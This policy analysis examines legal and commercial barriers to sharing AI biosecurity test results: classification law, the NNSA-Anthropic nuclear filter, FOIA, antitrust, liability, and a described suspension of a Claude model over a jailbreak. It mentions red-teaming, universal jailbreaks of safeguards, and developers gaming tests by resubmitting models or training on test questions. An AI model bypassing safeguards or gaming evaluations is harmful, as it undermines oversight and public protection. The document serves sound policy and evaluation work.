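Information can also stay secret for longer than is useful. If officials cannot settle on an earlier release date, the order's default is ten years, by which time the tested model will be long out of use. Officials may instead tie the release to an event. For a weakness in a safeguard, this could be the developer's confirmation that it has repaired every affected model. Officials are also supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt that it needs protection. Using these two provisions could avoid some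 of the problem without changing the law.

### Why nuclear secrecy law reaches further

Nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects a category of information called Restricted Data. *Subpart A—Introduction*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines this as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department decides otherwise.

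Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". It is secret from the start, even if a student works it out alone from library books, whereas ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can go to prison. The government can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

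In 1979, a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had put together from public material and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time. Zhang and Henderson see an obvious parallel with a language model that assembles a weapon design from public sources, and think there is a high chance that a court would hold its developer liable. They add that if someone can extract nuclear secrets from an open-weight model's parameters, the parameters themselves might be Restricted Data.

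This is a reasonable warning to developers, but the law is less settled than it sounds. The *Progressive* ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The Energy Department's rules, in eCFR's *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, also weaken the idea that all nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created. Before classifying new information, officials must find that its release would cause undue risk, and consider whether it is already widely known. If they have significant doubt, they cannot classify it. The department may classify information that a private party produced without any government contract, but only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can do this, and they must do it in writing and publish a notice. A developer whose model produced a bomb design would still be unwise to publish it before knowing whether the department would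 classify it.

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The same Energy Department rules list biology and medicine among the basic sciences whose findings officials should generally presume unclassified. Under the executive order, officials may classify information about developing weapons of mass destruction, which can include biological weapons, but only if the government owns or controls the information or it was produced by or for the government. The order also forbids classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

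A university laboratory or an AI company that makes a dangerous biological discovery with its own money can usually discuss it without breaking secrecy law, even if doing so might be unwise. This makes cooperation easier, because experts can write good biological tests, and engineers can read them, without security clearances. But the government cannot rely on classification to stop a company from publishing something dangerous, so it has to rely on voluntary agreements or other laws.

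The boundary is less clear once a company works with the government. If a contractor, licensee or grantee produces information that it thinks should be secret, it must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to make it secret. A voluntary testing agreement might put a developer in one of these groups. Even if it does not, results the developer produces for officials could count as government information. A company might then fear that handing over its own findings will limit what it can say about them. The agreement should settle this before testing begins, for instance by listing the company's existing tests and results as its own.

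### The filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best public example of a government agency helping a company use secret knowledge that most of the company's staff could not access. It began in April 2024. By November, NNSA experts were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for dangerous nuclear purposes, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024). After about a year of testing in a secure environment, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a filter to recognise conversations about making nuclear weapons.

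Anthropic could not see the NNSA's secrets, and did not want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. The two sides got round this as follows:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from its attacks to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that it could share with Anthropic's team.
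2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated several hundred artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. No real user had written them.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

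The first step mattered most because the NNSA only had to describe what a worrying conversation looks like, without explaining why each sign was worrying. An engineer does not need to know the underlying physics to build a filter from that description.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. However, the finding of no false alarms is based on few harmless prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts. Because every error was a missed weapons prompt, the 3.8% error rate implies that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven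 chance of flagging none of the 80.

Real conversations did prove harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. Anthropic caught these errors with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running and so had not written the prompts to suit it. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

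The announcement also shows that test results can stay secret even after a successful project. Anthropic published the filter's accuracy but not how much knowledge of nuclear weapons the NNSA found in Claude when red-teaming it, so outsiders learned almost nothing about the model's capabilities.

### What would not carry over to biology

Anthropic suggests that other areas of national security could copy this partnership. Much of the procedure would work for biology. Officials could list warning signs that they are allowed to share, and both sides could use artificial prompts, though the resulting filter would probably do worse.

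The NNSA could distinguish fairly cleanly between nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In biology, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words for different purposes. A list of warning signs can't tell them apart, so a biological filter would need information about the user or would have to block some legitimate scientists.

Anthropic notes that conversations about nuclear matters are rare, so a few false alarms are easy to handle. But students, doctors and researchers ask about biology all the time. If a service had a million harmless biology conversations a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have 10,000 false alarms a day. The nuclear test used far too few harmless prompts to rule out a 1% false alarm rate.

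A third difference is that one agency, the NNSA, has unusual authority over nuclear weapons knowledge. When it confirms that a label is right, a company has little reason to ask anyone else. Knowledge of biological threats is spread across defence, health, homeland security and intelligence agencies, as well as universities and companies, and their experts may disagree about which answers are dangerous. CAISI's taskforce could settle some disagreements among agencies, but it would still need outside biologists to say how much legitimate research a filter would disrupt.

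If most of the warning signs in a biological evaluation come from published science, officials can explain to engineers why the signs matter, and outside biologists can check them. The secret part of the evaluation can then be small. It might cover, for example, intelligence about a particular group's plans or the results of government defence research.

### Ways for developers to learn more

A company can ask the government to give some of its staff security clearances. Cleared engineers can read the secret annex, ask the testers questions and judge whether the graders were right. But agencies should start the clearance process only when a person needs access, and should clear no more people than the work requires, so a company cannot expect clearances for a whole safety team. The few who get them cannot explain to uncleared colleagues why they want a change.

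The engineers may also have trouble making the repair. Training examples that restate secret information in new words are secret too, so they could not put them on the company's ordinary computers. A filter trained on such examples might also need protection if someone could extract the information from it. Clearances help most when a cleared engineer can turn a secret finding into an instruction that officials agree is safe to share, as the NNSA did with its warning signs.

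Another option is to replace the secret test with an unclassified one that measures similar skills using published or harmless material. Developers could run it as often as they liked, and experts without security clearances could check it. Hong and colleagues similarly used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one in their laboratory trial.

A substitute test may not measure the skill that worries officials. They could check by running both tests on the same models in a secure setting, then tell developers how closely the results agree. With only half a dozen models, however, close agreement could be luck. It could also disappear once developers start training their models on the substitute, so officials would have to repeat the comparison for new models and replace questions that no longer work. This would take time from specialists with security clearances, who are already scarce.

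Officials reveal the least when they report only whether a model passed. That may be enough to decide whether to delay a release, but it does little to help an engineer fix the model. It also encourages companies to keep trying. If a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each time, a company that submits seven slightly different versions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Officials can limit the number of attempts or change the questions, but both make it harder to check whether a fix has worked.

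Limited feedback would be better if it also included the general type of failure, its seriousness, and whether the problem lay in the model or its filters. Testers can usually say publicly what kind of danger they are looking for, even if the questions are secret. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wants CAISI to "define, and publish, what it's testing for". He was commenting on the May 2026 agreements, and his advice makes even more sense for biology, where much of the background is already public.

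Running the model on government systems protects the test questions well. The developer never sees them, so it cannot train on them, and officials can test freely without leaving records on the developer's computers. However, the developer has to let a copy of its model, perhaps one without safeguards, leave its own systems, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. The government also needs enough computing power and expertise to run the model well.

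A copy on a government computer may also lack the filters, account bans and human reviewers that the public product has. This kind of secret testing is therefore better suited to measuring capabilities than safeguards. The company's safeguards can mostly be tested in unclassified settings, as UK AISI did.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are well suited to hosting classified tests. They have secure buildings, powerful computers and scientists with security clearances, and some of the laboratories helped build the nuclear filter. Using these facilities could cost a small body like CAISI less than building its own.

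But the laboratories have other work and are best known for nuclear weapons, so a biological test might need specialists from elsewhere. Each extra host also adds to the security risk that CSIS raised. And testing hosted by the Energy Department depends on the government's relations with the AI company. President Trump's dispute with Anthropic, for example, put the company's joint nuclear work with the department in doubt.

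For most biological tests, an unclassified substitute looks like the best starting point, with a few engineers who hold security clearances to handle findings it misses. The order has an emergency rule that lets an agency share classified information with people who lack clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The rule could help if officials discovered an attack in progress, but it is a poor basis for routine testing because a worrying score weeks before a model's release would rarely count as an imminent threat.

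### Foreign staff and allied governments

AI developers employ people from many countries. The order's three conditions for access do not mention citizenship, but American agencies normally give clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. The engineer who knows most about a filter may therefore be unable to read the report on its failure. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American finding about one of its models might have to be sent abroad to reach the people who could act on it. Assigning the repair to an American colleague solves the legal problem, but it wastes time and may produce a worse repair, two drawbacks that unclassified feedback avoids.

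Classified biological information is easier to share with an allied government than classified nuclear information. Under the executive order, an American agency can give ordinary classified information to a foreign government if the agency that produced it agrees, or if a law or presidential direction allows it. CAISI could in principle send a secret biological finding to UK AISI this way. If the finding contained material from several agencies, each might have to agree, which could take longer than the time left before a model's release.

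The limits on sharing Restricted Data are much tighter. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, cooperation on civilian nuclear energy may not include Restricted Data about designing or building weapons. The president can allow more sharing for military purposes, such as helping an ally judge an enemy's nuclear capabilities, but only under a formal agreement and after deciding that the exchange does not create an unreasonable risk. The United States can exchange information that would improve another country's weapon designs only if that country has already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Most members of the international network of AI institutes could therefore never take part fully in a nuclear test like the NNSA's. In biology, they could at least share everything based on published science.

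If Britain gives the United States a finding in confidence, American officials must protect it at least as well as Britain requires. Under the order, a leak is presumed to damage national security, so officials don't have to show what the damage would be. The same applies to results that American officials produce under a joint arrangement that requires confidentiality. After a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI, an American developer could therefore have to wait for both governments to agree on what it may be told.

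If the country that supplied the information needs only light protection for it, the order lets American officials use rules less strict than those for Confidential material and show the information to people who need it but have no clearance. UK AISI could use this provision by stating, when it sends a finding, that the developer's engineers may read it. The two institutes could also agree before a joint test which results will go straight to the developer, so that nobody has to negotiate this after finding a dangerous weakness.

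## Commercial and legal reasons to withhold results

Most biological test results are probably unclassified, so secrecy law does not stop a developer from sharing them. The developer may still withhold them because a competitor could learn from them, a journalist could get them from an agency, or a victim's lawyer could use them in court. Officials could also use them against the developer in ways it did not foresee. American law offers some protection against these risks, but Congress wrote most of it with other subjects in mind.

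### Trade secrets and public records

A detailed evaluation can show how a company trained its model, how it combines its filters and how good an unreleased product is. A rival could copy a cheap, accurate filter or use a weakness in its own advertising. Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It normally remains a trade secret when the owner gives it to officials in confidence. An official who discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

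Public-records law is a bigger worry. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a competitor, can request a federal agency's records, and the agency may have to release them. Exemption 4 of the act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. A company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy. Agencies normally have to warn the company before they release such material, and the company can sue to stop them.

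If a developer runs a private virology test and sends CAISI the score, the exemption probably covers it. The company has less protection if CAISI runs the test, though that score is more trustworthy, because courts have generally held that an agency does not "obtain" from a company information that the agency generates itself.

A cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together, can close much of this gap. The laboratory must protect the commercial information the company brings. It may also withhold the joint results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. Few AI models stay in use that long, so this gives companies almost complete commercial protection. NIST can sign such agreements, but it has not published its contracts with the five developers that CAISI tests, so outsiders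 cannot tell whether they include this protection.

Commercial exemptions offer little protection for results that are dangerous but not commercially valuable. If CAISI found a serious biological danger in an open-weight model from a developer that keeps nothing secret, Exemption 4 would probably not apply. The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for hazardous biological information, so officials would need another reason to refuse a request, such as classification. The exemptions also do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, and a court can order a company to hand over the same documents in a lawsuit, usually under a confidentiality order.

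The opposite danger is that companies claim too much confidentiality. Because the Supreme Court's test depends largely on how the owner treats the information, a developer can help make an embarrassing but harmless fact confidential by never publishing it. Someone who disagrees may have to sue, as the Protect Democracy Project did over the White House's testing framework. An agreement could avoid some of these disputes by listing what will be public whatever the result, such as the model's name, the dates of testing and the general type of test.

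UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law applies to it. Officials must weigh the public interest in releasing information before they withhold it to protect commercial interests, although a separate exemption protects information given in confidence. A developer that sends one report to both institutes therefore has to check how well it is protected under two sets of rules.

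### Competition law

Developers have good safety reasons to share dangerous results with each other, since a method that defeats one company's filter may defeat another's. But competition authorities are suspicious when rivals exchange private information. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors only exchange information, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm, and ask in particular whether the exchange makes it easier to coordinate prices or output.

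Under competition law, sharing a description of a weakness in a biological filter is much less risky than discussing planned release dates, computing budgets or prices, which engineers can leave out. Safety and competition are harder to separate if several developers agree that none of them will release a model above a certain score until they have better safeguards. This might be a sensible precaution, but it is also an agreement between rivals to keep products off the market. The legal risk is much lower if each company reads the same result and decides alone.

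There is little official guidance on how US competition law applies to sharing test results. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, but that statement covers only cybersecurity. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable reply takes time and does not stop a private party from suing for three times its losses.

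The Belfer Center describes a stronger protection in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under section 708, the government can bring companies together to plan for an emergency, and companies that follow an approved agreement can cite it as a defence against some antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic. The report discusses it mainly as a way to organise manufacturing, but an agreement to exchange warnings about biological capabilities might also qualify as preparation for national defence. When the report was published, the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a developer would first have to check that Congress had renewed it.

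Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than trade secrecy. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some findings under their own agreement, which suggests that their lawyers consider the risk manageable.

### Could the 2015 cyber law cover biology?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to the protection that developers would want. At the end of November 2026, it was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and short extensions followed, according to the law firm Hunton. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal ran until 30 September, and Congress then passed the current stopgap extension.

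MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep this provision. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Government funding also runs out after 11 December, and another stopgap is expected, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. That stopgap could also extend the cyber law, but companies would struggle to base a permanent sharing programme on a law that may expire every few months.

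While it remains in force, this one law addresses most of the obstacles. Companies that share qualifying information are protected from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, agencies do not have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and companies can share it without losing their right to keep legal advice confidential. Hunton also lists limits on how regulators may use the information.

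However, the law covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", and its definitions concern attacks on computer systems and the data in them. It would probably cover a report that thieves had tried to steal a model's parameters, but almost certainly not a report that the model gives novices good advice about virology. A jailbreak is harder to classify. It defeats a control in a computer system, but a biological filter exists to protect the public rather than the system, so a cautious lawyer would not rely on the law when reporting one. The House's version would add a definition of AI and address AI used for cybersecurity, which would not help much with biology either.

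Even for cyber information, the protection covers only the act of sharing. It would stop some lawsuits over a warning a company passed on, but the company could still face a claim for harm its model caused.

Congress could pass a similar law for biological findings, but besides protecting the companies that share, it would need to limit who may receive each kind of result, along the lines of the Forum's tiers. A detailed biological result may become more dangerous as more people receive it, unlike a cyber indicator, such as the internet address of an attacker's computer, which becomes more useful as more defenders receive it.

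### When a test result becomes evidence

A developer that finds a danger while testing its model creates evidence that it knew about the danger. The United States has no special liability rule for AI, so a victim would normally sue under state tort law. As the Belfer Center explains, the victim would have to show that the developer had a duty to take care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused the injury. A test report could help prove that the developer failed in its duty by showing that it released a model it knew to be dangerous. The report could also help the victim answer the argument that nobody could have foreseen the attacker's crime.

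Suppose the company that makes a model called Juniper tells the government in March that the model's filter misses some dangerous questions about ripening blue cheese. It starts a repair but keeps selling the model. In May a man follows Juniper's advice and poisons his dinner guests, and in June the company finishes the repair. Under the federal rules of evidence, the guests generally cannot use the June repair to prove negligence, because courts do not want to discourage people from fixing things after an accident. But that rule covers only steps taken after the injury, so the guests' lawyers can ask for the March report and probably use it.

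A company gains little legal protection by withholding a report of a dangerous test result from the government. If the company is sued, the opposing lawyers can demand its own copy of the report and its engineers' messages about it. Most of the legal risk therefore comes from knowing about the danger. Sharing the report adds somewhat to that risk because someone outside the company then has a copy. If the company's lawyers commissioned the test, sharing may also forfeit the right to keep the report confidential. Skipping the test carries legal risk too, because a company can be found negligent for missing a danger that a careful developer would have found, and it would look careless if its competitors routinely ran that test.

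The Belfer Center sets out two ways to write a clearer law. One is based on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test their models before release, and keep the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. A developer that followed an adequate plan in good faith would have had a reasonable defence. If a developer skipped the tests, a court would have presumed it was careless unless the developer could show otherwise.

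The other approach is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The Belfer Center compares this to the old rule for people who keep wild animals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would apply strict liability to the most powerful general-purpose models. It would cover catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill's findings state that no individual victim or smaller company using the model could absorb or insure such losses.

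Strict liability would remove one reason to avoid testing. If a developer has to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, a damaging report adds less to its liability, and finding the problem early is one of the few ways to reduce that liability. Knowledge could still affect punitive damages. However, a pandemic could cost more than any developer is worth, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing them gives it no further reason to be careful. The Belfer Center reasonably concludes that lawsuits should not be the main way to prevent biological harm, and prefers safety rules that apply before release.

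Courts may also have to decide whether existing protections cover AI. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, and AI developers have tried to rely on it. The Belfer Center considers that defence particularly weak for a biological design tool, because the tool itself generates the sequence. Scholars disagree about whether making developers liable for a model's answers would restrict free speech.

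### The case for a safe harbour, and against one

SecureBio wants the federal government to protect AI developers from liability if they submit their models to independent biological testing and deal with the risks that the testers find. This kind of conditional legal protection is called a safe harbour. Developers could already be sued if their models contribute to real harm, so the protection would give them a reason to look for problems early, when they can still fix them.

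The Belfer Center's proposal would limit its safe harbour to companies that do more than the minimum by arranging independent audits, conducting thorough red-teaming and connecting their models to synthesis screening. It would also keep binding safety rules, with fines for companies that broke them. Neither proposal specifies how much liability a company would escape, and SecureBio does not define what counts as dealing with a risk. That definition would decide most of the difficult cases. For example, a developer whose filter stops 90% of dangerous requests might claim protection when someone misuses the answer to one that got through.

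The main objection is that immunity weakens the incentive to take care. Once a company has qualified, further spending on safety brings it no legal benefit, so it has a reason to do only what the test requires. Tests miss some dangers, and new ones appear after release. Developers may also pick lenient evaluators if they are free to choose. If an attack happens, the victims may get no compensation from the company whose model contributed to it.

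A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. Congress could bar victims from using a result shared with CAISI to prove what the developer knew, but still let them prove negligence in other ways. Or it could follow SB 1047 and let testing count in the developer's favour, while allowing victims to show that the company was still careless. The second option looks better because it rewards testing without hiding the most relevant evidence from a court. Under either rule, a developer should lose its protection if it concealed a result or failed to make a repair it had promised.

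A more general immunity could remove much of the reason for these proposals. The Belfer Center notes that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. That would cover use in a biological attack. If every developer gets this protection without testing anything, a safe harbour offers much less to those that do test.

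It is hard to know how much commercial and legal concerns affect what developers share today, because a company that withheld a biological test result on legal advice would be unlikely to say so.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers also have to consider how officials will respond to unfavorable results. The most dramatic example so far is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which concerned cybersecurity rather than biology.

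Before Fable 5 was released, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company expected that someone eventually would. In what SecureBio calls back-channel talks, officials still raised fears that users could get past the safeguards and use the model to attack software.

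On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it, under the department's export control powers, to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. The department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

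Anthropic complied but objected to the evidence and the procedure. The letter did not explain the security concern, and the company says officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

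The government has said less in public. When it lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching people who are not supposed to have it. There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a fear, because foreign hackers can use the model as soon as a working jailbreak spreads. Officials can lift a mistaken suspension but cannot undo the attacks. They may also have been reluctant to describe the jailbreak in a letter. But Anthropic needed those details to repair the model, and the argument for speed does not explain why the order left American users free to try the same method.

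The department lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and the department let some users return to Mythos 5. DW describes these users as a small group of American cybersecurity companies. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department withdrew them (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

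A developer's lawyer might conclude that the company should tell officials as little as possible. By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and a universal jailbreak is more serious than the narrow one Anthropic describes in Fable 5. If officials had applied the same standard to biological safeguards, they could have taken many of those systems off the market. A company that expected this would have good reason to deny the institute access to its filters.

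But staying silent would probably not have protected Anthropic. By its account, someone had shared the jailbreak with the government, and the company had to work out which report had caused the order. It got its models back by cooperating with officials. The thousands of hours of testing did not prevent the suspension, but Anthropic could cite them when it argued that the safeguards were strong.

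### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 gave developers a different reason for caution. It followed Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude, rather than any test result. Defence officials wanted to use the models they bought for any lawful purpose, and did not think a supplier should limit military operations. They had a point, since elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and commanders need to know that their equipment will work when it is needed.

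This would have justified buying from another company. The designation went further, because it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' defence work. Federal procurement law uses the term mainly for the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, which does not fit an American company that had openly refused a contract condition. The dispute also put the company's nuclear safety work in doubt, so another developer might reasonably fear that officials could use a frank report on its model's biological capabilities against it in a later, unrelated disagreement.

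Exemption 4 and research agreements restrict what the government may tell outsiders, but not how the government itself uses the information. A testing agreement could name the offices that may see a result and the purposes they may use it for. That would discourage casual misuse, but an agreement with CAISI could not take away the powers Congress has given to the Commerce Department or the Pentagon.

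Only a law could do that, and it would have to leave room for emergencies. A government would have little reason to ask for test results if it could not act on a serious biological danger they revealed. Anthropic itself thinks that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process might let officials suspend a model immediately over a biological finding, but require them to show the evidence within days to a few of the company's engineers, who would have security clearances if necessary. The suspension would then end automatically unless officials answered the company's objections in writing.

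## Industry bodies and independent evaluators as intermediaries

A company that hesitates to send a test result directly to the government could give it to an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that wrote the reporting tiers, passes findings between its members. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio run tests themselves and report to the developer, governments and sometimes the public.

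### What an intermediary can add

Suppose the company behind Juniper finds a wording that gets cheesemaking advice past the model's filter. If it tells only the government, officials learn that one model has a flaw. If it tells an industry body with six members, the other five companies can try the wording on their own models, and three of them may find that it works. The industry body then knows that four of the six models share the flaw, which no company could have found out alone. It could pass this on to the agency responsible for cheese without naming the companies.

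Companies would probably report more if officials could not trace a finding to them, because officials cannot suspend a model they cannot identify. But officials also could not check the finding or press the developer to fix the model, and with only six candidates they might guess which model it was anyway. Anonymity works best for warnings about a trend. If most new models have become much better at troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, vaccine planners can use that information without knowing which models improved.

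An independent evaluator can also keep its test questions secret from the company whose model it is testing, and check claims made by both the company and the government. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, officials thought it justified a suspension, and outsiders had no way to tell who was right. If a similar dispute arose over a biological safeguard, an evaluator that both sides trusted could repeat the demonstration and report how much help the model gave.

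### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with each other, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta are not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements, while xAI has such an agreement but does not belong to the Forum.

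Members may share weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks; threats to the models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons. A way around a biological filter would count as a weakness, and an alarming score on a virology test would fall under capabilities of concern.

The Frontier Model Forum has explained the rules of the agreement more fully than how a report moves through the system. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum built legal and technical systems that let companies talk candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with competition law. It tries to get each finding to the teams that build the relevant defences. Those teams may use the finding only for nine listed purposes, such as improving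 safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so the agreement does not allow a company to use a rival's bad result to win customers.

The Forum does not say whether every member receives every report, whether recipients learn who sent it, or whether they must confirm that they have fixed the problem. The closest thing to an example is from before the agreement, when the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies after Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

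In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on its first year of information-sharing in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used this information to write guidance on how models should respond to biological and cyber requests with both good and bad uses, and to build related test sets. Some of this material may never become public, because the Forum releases work on biological threats only after specialists have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream*.

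These claims are plausible, but the Forum gave no numbers and no example of a repair. Its description would fit even if one of the six companies had sent all the reports. The Forum could publish how many reports members had exchanged, how many of the six had contributed and how long repairs usually took, since none of these figures would help an attacker.

Governments were still not part of the arrangement in May 2026, nearly three years after the Forum received a mandate that included them. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first and to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners", but gave no date for either. Members can still talk to governments individually, as several do through CAISI, but officials do not get the combined picture that is the main reason for having an industry body.

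The Frontier Model Forum also keeps its work separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. In a presentation to a NIST workshop, it said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its reason is that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report. This is probably true, especially for early signs that may turn out to mean nothing. However, this separation also means that six companies could all know about a serious biological danger while no government did. The Forum could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a level of danger at which a finding goes to officials, along with the company's name.

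### How SecureBio works as an evaluator

Unlike the Forum, which depends on what its members choose to send, an independent evaluator produces its own evidence. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. SecureBio's published principles cover money, editing and the secrecy of its tests.

SecureBio asks some companies to pay the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others, and it discloses the arrangement in every public report. It does not allow payment to depend on the result or developers to control its research. It chooses its own methods, but developers can advise it on how to get the best performance from a model.

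Before publishing a report, SecureBio shows it to the developer, which may identify confidential business information for removal. The developer is not allowed to use this review to hide poor performance or other unfavourable findings. SecureBio removes hazardous details itself, guided by the BioTIER question set or by advice from academia, civil society and governments. If it removes anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. When it considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot quote its findings out of context.

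SecureBio keeps some questions entirely to itself so that it can detect models that have trained on its tests. On its private tests, developers receive only overall scores and not the answers, which makes it hard to train a model on individual questions. Contracts also forbid such training. Withholding these details means engineers learn less about what went wrong, which is a milder form of the problem that secret government tests create.

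SecureBio's reports on two OpenAI models show how these rules work in practice. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) had access from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological filters off. The model still refused many of the agent tasks, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model and its previous version. They did not systematically try to break the safeguards and said they did not know how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

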